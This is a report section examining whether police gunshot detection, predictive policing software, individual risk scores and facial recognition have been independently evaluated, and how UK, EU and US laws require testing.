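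On December 2, Phoenix's council voted eight to one to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY. The city already owns the 291 sensors and is paying for a subscription to keep using them. The police commander in charge told Buchanan that crime had fallen in the targeted areas, but admitted there were too many variables to credit FireFLY. Buchanan also quotes a 2026 research review that concluded gunshot detection "has not resulted in consistent crime reduction", though most of that research concerns ShotSpotter. The outside evidence on FireFLY is a limited university study from 2021, which found "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous evaluation. Five years later, the council relied largely on the police department's own figures when it renewed the system.

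Chicago made the opposite decision and is now reconsidering it. The city had been ShotSpotter's largest customer, with sensors across 12 police districts. It bought the system in 2018 for $33 million by piggybacking on a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had put out to tender. In late 2020, eight months before the inspector general published the review, it extended the deal to 2023. Reed (2026) reports in *Gunshot detection tech's future on Chicago ballots as Johnson pushes pilot* that Mayor Brandon Johnson kept a campaign promise by ending the contract in 2024, dismissing the sensors as "walkie talkies on a stick".

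Homicides then fell by about 29% in 2025, and by about 32% in the neighborhoods that had lost their sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Johnson cites the decline as a sign that the city may not need the technology. It is good evidence that removing the sensors did not cause a surge in killings. But homicides may have been falling for other reasons, and the effect of a system that saved a few lives a year would be hard to detect in a drop of that size.

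In November 2026, more than 72% of voters supported bringing back gunshot detection, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). The ballot question described a technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected", but did not mention that it might also alert them to fireworks.

The city has promised a better test this time. It has bids from nine companies, including SoundThinking, and in October its chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a pilot in six districts to "independently evaluate vendors' claims" under real conditions. The city could choose three of the districts at random, switch the sensors on there first, and fire test shots and fireworks in all six. But it has released few details, and it changed the plan in November. The pilot may not start until early 2027.

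Some aldermen see the pilot as a delaying tactic. On November 18, the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain why not, according to *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026). If Roberts awards one by then, Chicago will have chosen its supplier before the pilot produces any results.

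## Whether risk scores and crime forecasts passed independent evaluation

The best-known crime forecasting software was better than human analysts at picking out risky blocks, but independent evaluations have not shown that it reduced crime. Risk scores for individuals have a weaker record. Police in Chicago and Los Angeles each used them for years before an outside body published a review, and neither review found clear evidence of a benefit.

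### How PredPol chose where to send officers

PredPol, a California company that later changed its name to Geolitica, sold software that ranks small areas by how likely a crime is there during the next shift. Its developers explain the method, which borrows a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, in a paper by Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The software divides a police district into boxes 150 meters square and calculates a risk for each one:

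risk = *μ* + the sum, over all past crimes in the box, of *θω*e^(−*ω* × days since the crime)

Here *μ* is the box's long-term crime rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of reports. The rest of the formula raises the risk after each new crime, because offenders often return to places they have recently targeted. *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and *ω* determines how quickly the effect fades.

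Suppose a box has a long-term rate of 0.02 crimes a day (about seven a year), *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.018 to today's risk, nearly doubling it. After 30 days, it adds only 0.001. In Los Angeles, the software updated its estimates at 4 a.m. each day and mapped the 20 riskiest boxes for each shift. Commanders told officers to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

The long-term crime rate probably affected the forecasts more than the "aftershocks" of recent crimes did. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the forecast boxes appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days.

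### The developers' trial in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first measured accuracy using map boxes that patrol officers never saw. In two districts of Kent, England, and one division of Los Angeles, the software and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift. The researchers calculated what share of the targeted crimes, such as burglary and car theft, fell inside the boxes, and how well a simple map of the past week's crimes would have done.

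| District | Software | Analyst | Map of past week's crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software clearly outperformed analysts who spent 1.5 to 4 hours a day on the task, but in every district more than 90% of crimes happened outside the boxes it flagged.

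The software used a year of data and the simple map used only a week, which may explain part of the difference. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared the methods in a simulation of Baltimore. A standard hot-spot map became more accurate when it used the same year of data as PredPol, but it was still less accurate.

The second part of the trial tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. On each of 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, officers received either the software's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The design was strong because the same officers worked in the same places under both methods.

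On software days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, which is the widely quoted 7.4% reduction. The percentage is relative to the amount of crime that Mohler and colleagues estimated would occur with no patrol in the boxes. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

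The two effects differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, but the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.7 on that difference. Chance could easily explain it, so the result does not show that patrolling the software's boxes prevented more crime than patrolling the analysts' boxes. Patrol time was not random either. Officers visited the boxes in their spare time, and they had less of it on days when crime kept them busy. High crime may therefore have reduced patrol time, which would make patrols look more effective than they were.

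A more direct test is to compare total crime under the two methods. The Foothill division used each for 62 days, with 346 crimes on the software days and 347 on the analyst days. These figures give no sign that the software was better than the analysts, although a reduction of a few percent could go unnoticed in numbers this small.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programs, still rates the model "Promising" based on this one trial. It describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' predictions, but Mohler and colleagues did not measure that. A police buyer who relied on the register would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

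The trial was not independent. Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces that hosted the trials. The researchers disclosed the company ties in the paper. The lack of independence doesn't make the results wrong, and a random draw limits how far researchers can influence them, but police still had reason to want a second trial run by someone else.

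Los Angeles instead kept using the software. More than seven years after the trial began, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The review found that officers usually spent little time in the boxes, and that much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or just driving through. Its main conclusion, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*, was that the department's data were inadequate for determining how its programs had affected crime. The department has since ended its contract with the company.

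### RAND's trial in Shreveport

Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013 and saw crime fall by 8% and 9% there while it rose elsewhere, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. The police then expanded PredPol to the whole city. The two zones may have differed from the rest of Atlanta in other ways, so choosing the zones at random would have made the comparison much more informative.

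In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomized trial using a forecasting model they had built themselves. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the research organization RAND evaluated it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The model divided the city into 400-foot squares and estimated each square's chance of at least one property crime in the next month. The police marked squares with a chance of 40% to 60% in orange and those above 60% in red.

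RAND researchers matched six police districts in pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to use the forecasts. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had money for overtime patrols, so the trial tested whether forecasts were a better guide than the maps police already had. The researchers found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

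The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. It covered six districts with widely varying monthly crime counts, so it had little chance of detecting a modest effect. The police also did not carry out the plan consistently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours spent on the program fell by more than 60% over the course of the trial.

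Results also differed between commands. Two districts under one commander used dedicated patrols that asked residents about recent property crimes, and in the first four months their property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts. The third district used fewer officer hours, focused on truancy and drugs, and saw no significant change. The 35% drop is statistically significant, but it covers only one commander's districts for part of the trial. If the drop was real, it may have been due more to the patrol tactics than to the map.

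RAND's result is also weak evidence about PredPol, which used a different model and updated its boxes every day. Shreveport deserves credit for comparing its forecasts with conventional crime maps early on. The evaluators thought a forecast might help officers who were new to an area, but were not convinced that police needed one as well as a conventional map.

### The Plainfield predictions

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by journalists at The Markup, reports that fewer than half a percent of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, came true. The Markup gives the details in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

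The reporters had found PredPol's predictions for 38 police departments on an unsecured server. To judge the predictions' accuracy, they also needed records of when officers had visited the predicted locations, because a visit might have prevented the crime. Only Plainfield supplied enough of these records. The other departments either lacked them or would not release them, so outsiders could not run the same check on their predictions.

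Between February and December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, and officers visited the boxes for only 129 of them. The Markup excluded those and compared the remaining 23,631 with crime reports. It counted a prediction as correct if the right type of crime happened in the box during the shift, and it enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for imprecise addresses. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. For burglary, 0.1% were correct.

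These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It made 80 predictions a day in a city that averaged about one relevant crime a day, so roughly 98% of them would have been wrong even if it had predicted every crime. Measured the same way, the software's success rate in the Los Angeles trial was also low, at around 1%, with 46 crimes correctly predicted in Southwest using about 4,700 boxes. Mohler and colleagues instead reported the share of crimes that fell inside boxes. By that measure, the software predicted 34 of Plainfield's 336 relevant crimes, or 10%, which is as good as its best result in Kent.

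The Markup concludes that the predictions were only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That is too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and a box placed at random would have contained one of those crimes about once in 2,100 attempts. The software's boxes did so about once in 180. But beating random placement is easy because crime is concentrated in a few places. In Seattle, half of reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The Markup did not compare the software with an ordinary hot-spot map or with boxes chosen by Plainfield's own officers, which would have been a more useful test.

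Plainfield police say they never used PredPol's predictions to direct patrols, although the contract listed a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino told The Markup. But PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the software's prediction boxes.

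When police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about their predictions, the company told them the software might not be very effective in communities with little crime. Plainfield could have discovered the problem before buying the software by asking for predictions for the previous year, comparing them with its own crime map, and asking its sergeants whether 80 boxes a day were any use. The journalists' evaluation came about five years after the predictions, when the company was about to close.

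### How recorded crime feeds back into forecasts

Forecasts can also affect the data police use for later forecasts. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have recorded 11 offenses in one and 10 in the other. If they always send their one spare patrol car to the neighborhood with more recorded crime, it goes to the first, where officers find another offense. The count is now 12 to 10, so the car goes there again. The second neighborhood's count never rises because nobody is looking there, and the record seems to confirm the forecast.

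*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, simulated feedback loops using PredPol's method. In one comparison of two areas, the true crime rates would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first. When the software used crimes that police had discovered on patrol, its recommendation varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right figure. When the researchers gave less weight to crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas, the recommendations stayed close to the correct share, although they were still noisy.

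The strength of this effect depends on how police learn about a crime. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts regardless of where police patrol, and those were the crimes PredPol predicted in Los Angeles. Police find drug offenses mainly where they look for them. A force can reduce the problem by leaving such offenses out of the forecast, but some of it will remain, because victims don't report crime equally everywhere and officers on patrol may record incidents that nobody would have reported.

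Patrols can also cause recorded crime to understate an area's risk. If officers prevent burglaries in a box, its recorded crime falls and the software may stop sending them there, even though the risk would return without them. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this and suggest adding patrol times and locations to it.

An analyst who marks last month's arrests on a map creates the same loop as the software. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol was generally fairer than hot-spot maps, both between racial groups and between neighborhoods. The Markup had earlier found that PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions disproportionately sent officers to poorer, Black and Latino neighborhoods. Both findings can be true, because the simulation compared PredPol with other maps, while The Markup compared the areas it flagged with the population. A force deciding whether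 to replace its existing map needs the first comparison, though residents who wonder why police keep coming to their street may care more about the second.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment with forecast-based patrols. It recommends that an independent organization keep measuring the effects, such as minor drug arrests and police use of force, broken down by neighborhood and demographic group. The paper also argues that forecasts about individuals carry a greater risk of harm, partly because a false positive singles out a particular person.

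### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, Chicago police began a pilot that identified 426 people as at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The model used networks of people arrested together, so someone could score highly because people they had been arrested with had links to homicide victims. Those on the list were not necessarily on probation or parole, or identified by police intelligence as especially active criminals. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders, who decided what to do about them.

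*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the pilot had no detectable effect on the city's homicides. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, according to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*.

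The extra arrests could mean that the list correctly identified people who went on to shoot someone, or that detectives with an unsolved shooting looked at the list first. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers did use the list to find suspects. Their comparison supports this, because people with similar histories should commit shootings at similar rates whether or not police put them on a list. The comparison is not conclusive, since the matching may have missed something that made those on the list more dangerous. If officers did use the list to find suspects, later arrests are a poor test of its accuracy, because the list helped to cause them.

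The evaluation could have missed a modest benefit. Saunders and colleagues note that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have an annual risk of only 1%. At that rate, about four of the 426 people would be killed in a year, and a program that saved one or two of them would be hard to distinguish from chance. The pilot also didn't test any particular way of helping people, because officers had "no practical direction" about what to do with the names, so even an accurate list might not have prevented violence.

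Chicago's police replied that the researchers had judged "a very early version" of the list, which had since changed greatly and become part of the department's wider work, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That reasonably limits what the study shows about later versions, but it also means the department had expanded the program by the time the pilot's results came out. The new version needed its own evaluation, and the evidence that the first had failed to protect people was a reason to evaluate the new one before expanding the program.

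### The points system in Los Angeles

Los Angeles started scoring people in September 2011 under a program called Operation LASER. Unlike Chicago's list, the program used a formula simple enough to work out by hand. A person got five points each for being a gang member, being on parole or probation, having a past arrest with a handgun, and having a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. The program labeled the 12 people with the most points in each area "Chronic Offenders", and analysts produced bulletins about them for officers.

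The points for police contacts create a feedback loop like the one in place-based forecasts. A bulletin encourages officers to look for someone, and if they stop that person in connection with a gun incident, the new record can raise the person's score. From 2017, each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years added five points. The instructions included no guidance on arrests that didn't lead to a conviction.

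The Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas and found that they ran the program in very different ways. Five picked some people through informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all. Three included people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the program was meant to reduce gun violence. Four areas sent letters to the people they selected, and two did no follow-up. Because of these differences, a citywide figure for the program's effect would have meant very little.

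The earlier evidence came from Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that had helped design the program and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in grant money the department spent. The firm reported that homicides in the first area to use LASER fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, while violent crime did not fall significantly in the 18 comparison areas. The result was promising, but the study could not show whether the points had identified the right people, because one area's homicides can change sharply from year to year and the program also included extra patrols in high-crime places.

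The Inspector General knew of no further studies, yet the program had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by 2018. The department suspended the scoring in August that year, after public criticism and during the review. In April 2019, a month after the review came out, the police chief planned to scrap the program, according to Police Magazine's *LAPD to Dump Program that Uses Data to ID Likely Offenders* (2019). The independent review therefore influenced the decision, but police had already used the scores for almost seven years.

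### Two British models that developers checked first

Durham Constabulary, in northeast England, did more testing before it used a score. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) predicted whether a person in custody would commit a serious offense (high risk), a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk) over the next two years. Custody officers could use the prediction when deciding whether to offer someone a rehabilitation program instead of prosecution. Jorgensen and colleagues list HART among the early uses of AI in policing.

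HART's developers, who included Durham police staff and Cambridge researchers, built the model from old custody records and tested it on later ones before it went into use. This is a better check than measuring accuracy on the cases the model learned from. They also decided in advance which mistakes mattered most, and built the model to avoid rating dangerous people as low risk, even if that meant rating more harmless people too highly. But the developers' test was not independent, and old records can't show whether officers make better decisions when they see the score.

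The National Data Analytics Solution, a project led by West Midlands Police with Home Office funding, built a Most Serious Violence model to predict who would commit a first serious offense with a gun or knife. Early accuracy figures looked good, but in 2020 the team discovered a coding flaw in how it had defined the training data. Accuracy was far lower once they corrected it, and the project stopped work on the model before any force had used it.

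This is the clearest example of testing preventing harm, and the check that mattered was fairly ordinary. Someone had to go back to the records and see whether they described what the model was supposed to predict. Because the flaw was in the data, the accuracy figures were wrong along with the model, and a buyer who asked only for the headline accuracy would have been falsely reassured.

### Why one score cannot pass every fairness test

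Even an honest and careful test can produce two opposite verdicts on whether a score is fair. One evaluator may ask whether a high-risk label means the same thing for two groups, so that the same share of those labeled high risk go on to offend. Another may ask whether harmless people in the two groups are equally likely to get the label. When the groups offend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both tests and also miss the same share of offenders in each group. The reason is a formula that follows from the definitions of the error rates:

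FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who go on to offend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who go on to offend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of future offenders whom the score fails to label high risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't offend but get the high-risk label anyway.

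Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A go on to offend, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 500 | 300 |
| Offenders labeled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who do not offend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-offenders labeled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, because 60% of the people who get it go on to offend. But among people who don't go on to offend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get the label as those in group B. Suppose the developer adjusts the score so that the false positive rate is 20% in both groups and the score still finds 60% of offenders. The label is then no longer equally reliable, because it is right for 75% of the people who get it in group A and 56% in group B.

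The conflict would disappear if the score predicted perfectly or the groups had equal base rates, but police can't count on either. A buyer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and has to do so before the test, because a buyer who sees the results first can nearly always find a measure that the product passes. The choice depends on what the police will do with the score. If a high score leads to repeated visits from officers, false positives harm people who would never have offended, so the false positive rate deserves the most weight. If it leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment, missing people who need help may be worse.

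The buyer also has to decide what counts as offending. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a tool with a single defined task can be tested for errors in each group before anyone uses it. This is an advantage of risk scores, but the test depends on accurate crime records. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in group A, its recorded base rate will be too high relative to group B's. If the score correctly flags someone whose crimes nobody detects, the test will count that person as a false positive. Convictions, arrests and victim surveys can give different results, so the buyer should choose one measure in advance and check whether another gives a similar result.

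### What police buy now

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. The favorable Los Angeles trial and the poor Plainfield figures therefore don't show whether ResourceRouter works. A department that buys or renews it in 2026 needs a test of the current product, ideally one that compares it with a free map of last year's crime.

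Some buyers have dropped the forecasts but kept the rest of the software. In 2022, Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic guidance on where to patrol. The department chose the cheapest, which shows commanders where officers have been and lets them set their own patrol areas. This version has no predictions to test, but a department would still need to check whether it improves patrols.

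British police forces are still considering forecasting and risk assessment where the law allows them. In a workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues, all three groups that rated hot-spot forecasting called it a medium risk, the same rating live facial recognition received. Two of the five groups that rated predictions of who will become a victim called them unacceptable. Under national guidance from 2025, forces should evaluate how AI tools affect different racial groups, but the guidance includes little advice on how to do it, and forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations. Police forces don't have to use the government's public register of algorithmic tools, and by 2025 it held only two entries from them, so the public can't use it to find out which forecasts their local force has bought or how anyone tested them.

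## Whether laws, audits and contracts make agencies test

Legal duties have made some police forces test their tools, and in Essex the results led the force to switch off its live facial recognition for more than six months. But few rules set a pass mark. A force can usually comply by testing a tool, considering the results and carrying on, and in many places it doesn't have to test at all.

### The Bridges ruling

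South Wales Police scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments during a live facial recognition pilot that began in 2017. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, once in Cardiff city center and once at a defense exhibition. He sued with Liberty's support and lost in 2019, but won an appeal on three of five grounds in August 2020, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020).

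Two of those grounds concerned a flawed data protection assessment and the wide discretion officers had over where to put the cameras and who to put on the watchlist. The third was that South Wales Police had never checked whether its NEC software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

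The lower court had excused the force's failure to check its software for bias because there was no firm evidence of any. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said this put "the cart before the horse", since the public sector equality duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence. It also rejected the argument that having an officer review each alert was enough. People make mistakes too, and reviewing alerts doesn't show the force whether the software is biased.

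The force also relied on a review of its own records by Dominic Edgell, a police constable, who had looked at 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 124 were for men and 84 for women. The judges pointed out that nobody knew who had walked past without triggering an alert, because the system deletes those faces. If women made up half the crowd, the software wrongly flagged them about a third less often than men. If they made up a quarter, it wrongly flagged them about twice as often. A force needs a test with known volunteers to find out which is true.

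NEC had refused to release details of the photographs it used to train the software. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable but held that the force still had its own duty, which it could not delegate to a supplier. An expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had said the force would at least need to know the mix of people in the training data to confirm whether the software was biased. But NIST and the National Physical Laboratory test for bias without that information, so a vendor's secrecy is a weak reason not to test.

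Under the ruling, a force must try to find out whether its software is biased, but the equality duty doesn't oblige it to choose the fairest setting. The duty covers how a public body makes a decision, and a body that has rigorously considered the effects can decide how much weight to give them. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence the software was biased, and they granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. If someone challenged the police chiefs' decision to restore the lower threshold on the national database, a court applying this duty would ask whether they had properly considered the bias, not whether they had chosen the right threshold.

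### What forces did after the ruling

The judges said that police must meet the equality duty both before and after they adopt a policy. But the Metropolitan Police did not publish a bias test of its live system until more than two and a half years after the ruling, and the Home Office took over three years to commission one for the national database.

The duty can also fall on a body with little power to act. A force unhappy with the national database's results could stop searching or add its own checks, but it couldn't change the national threshold.

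Essex Police is the clearest case of the duty changing a deployment. At first the force seems to have relied on someone else's test. In its impact assessment, the force said it would set the match threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That figure came from the laboratory's test of the NEC software. Essex used Corsight's software, which has a different scale, and ran it at a threshold of 55. Critics including Big Brother Watch pointed out problems with the assessment.

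The force then commissioned two academic studies, which it said were part of its commitment to the equality duty. One indicated a possible bias in how often the system recognized people on the watchlist, and the other found no statistically relevant bias. Essex stopped its deployments after August 2025, worked with the supplier to update the software and asked for another academic assessment. In March 2026 it said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could resume deployments. It said the pause was a response to the early findings and not to the campaigners' criticism.

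The Essex system's recognition rate may matter more to a buyer than its possible bias. When Cambridge researchers tested the system with paid actors, it recognized only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the operational threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight's Apollo 4 software recognized 89% at the same threshold. The tests used different footage and perhaps different versions of the software, so Biometric Update's figures don't show which test better predicts performance on the street. But a force that had seen only the 89% figure would have expected to find far more wanted people than the Cambridge test suggests. A rule that covers only bias would not require a force to investigate that gap.

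The Metropolitan Police has since won a separate court case over its live facial recognition policy. The court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained clear and effective safeguards, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. This suggests that a force can fix the first problem in Bridges, officers' excessive discretion, by writing a better policy, although fixing the lack of evidence about bias requires testing.

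### The European Union's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act bans some police uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". The bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the act. Even then, they need a national law that permits it, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and approval from a judge or an independent authority. The act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

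The act's testing duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for biometric identification and for assessing the risk that a person will offend. Before selling such a system, the supplier must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended use. The Metropolitan Police did not define success in this way for its early trials. But the supplier chooses the thresholds, and the police buyer mainly has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assess its effects on people's rights. The act doesn't generally require the buyer to repeat the accuracy test on its own images.

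These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first. The delay fits the Policing Project's complaint that nobody has agreed on a standard way to test face recognition in operation. It also lets European police buy high-risk tools without these tests for another 16 months. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, so some tools may stay in use for years before anyone has to show that they meet the new requirements.

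### Federal, state and city rules in the United States

No general federal law requires American police to test AI tools. Federal agencies follow memoranda from the White House's budget office. The March 2024 version required them to test AI that affects people's rights in realistic conditions and to have someone outside the project evaluate it. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with a memorandum on "high-impact" AI that kept much of its structure. The new memorandum gave agencies a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their effects and monitoring them. It dropped a separate step on identifying and reducing discrimination, though agencies must still consider civil rights in their assessments.

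If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. Limited pilots can also be exempt. If a vendor withholds its code or data, the agency can query the system and study the outputs instead. The memorandum does not cover the state and local departments that do most American policing.

A Virginia law that took effect in 2022 sets a minimum accuracy for face recognition products used by police. The state's purchasing division can approve a product only if NIST has evaluated its algorithm. The algorithm must have had a true positive rate of at least 98% on a set of images relevant to the use, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Vendors must provide NIST results every year to keep their approval.

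Virginia's requirement of a 98% true positive score is easy to enforce and costs a small department almost nothing, but the standard is low. The best algorithms miss far fewer than 2% of people in NIST's mugshot tests, and the law doesn't require a test on an agency's own pictures. A true positive score also means little without the false positive rate. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the Cognitec software would have passed a 98% mark at a setting that often produced false matches in searches for Black women. Virginia's requirement that demographic differences be "minimal" could catch a problem like this, but the law doesn't define the word.

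Washington State's 2020 law requires an agency to test a face recognition service in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A department might argue that this requirement doesn't apply because a match is only a lead, not a decision. The law also requires the agency to make the supplier provide a technical connection that lets independent testers check the service for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If the testers find a material unfair difference, the supplier has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce it.

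Surveillance ordinances in San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle generally require departments to get approval from elected officials before they acquire or use a surveillance tool. Departments first publish a document explaining how they would use the tool and how it could affect residents' rights, which gives the public a chance to object. Such ordinances don't usually require a measured error rate, so a council can approve a gunshot detector after reading the manufacturer's accuracy claim.

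| Rule | What the test covers | Who tests | When | Who sees the results | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK equality duty | Possible bias | The force or a tester it hires | Before and during use | The force, and a court if someone sues | A court can declare the force's conduct unlawful |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy and risks | Mainly the supplier | Before sale, from December 2027 | Mainly regulators | The supplier can't lawfully sell the system |
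| US federal memorandum | Performance in expected use | The federal agency | Before use | Mainly the agency | The agency stops using it or grants a waiver |
| Virginia | The algorithm, on benchmark images | NIST | Before approval, then yearly | The public | The state refuses approval |
| Washington State | The service in operation, and differences between groups | The agency and independent testers | Before use, with later independent tests | The testers, agency and supplier | The supplier must reduce unfair differences |
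| City ordinances | Usually effects on rights, not error rates | The department writes an assessment | Before purchase or use | Elected officials and the public | Officials can refuse permission |

Washington's test comes closest to showing how well a department's system works, but Virginia's is the easiest to verify. A state could use both, with a benchmark like Virginia's to decide which products departments may buy and an operational test like Washington's to decide whether a department may turn its product on.

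### Britain's planned statute and watchdog

The British government's plan of November 4, 2026, would put more of these duties in one law. Police could use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence. The Home Office explains the second condition as police believing that wanted people could be in the area. The government would consult the new watchdog when writing a legally binding code of practice for all forces, and would write a separate code for businesses. The framework would also cover other public bodies, and the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing regulators, according to the government's formal response to the consultation.

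The plan defines who must be independent more clearly than what counts as passing. The required tests cover bias, but the announcement doesn't mention testing how often a system misses people or whether it helps solve crimes. It also doesn't specify whether a force must repeat the test when the vendor updates the software. It includes no promise to publish the results, although secrecy was one of the main complaints about the national database.

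In extreme cases the watchdog could seek an injunction, which would be a stronger remedy than the declaration Bridges obtained because a force that ignored an injunction would be in contempt of court. But unless the code limits how large a difference between groups can be, a force that tests its software, finds a large difference and keeps using the software may not have broken any rule. Police chiefs could again reverse a higher threshold under such a law.

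William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but listed many gaps in it. He asked who would decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen forces work differently at recent live deployments, which is a good argument for a common code. The government may settle some of these questions in its Police Reform Bill.

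JUSTICE wants the watchdog to set testing methods and performance benchmarks itself, and to have powers to demand information, issue compliance notices and publish its decisions. The power to demand information might have helped the data protection regulator learn sooner of the bias in the national search.

### Official guidance without a penalty

In England and Wales, the College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) tells police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. A force should first assess the legal, equality and data protection risks. It should then split its test data by groups that may be at risk of bias and compare the results. Staff should also check whether they can explain the tool's outputs, and security specialists should try to break into it.

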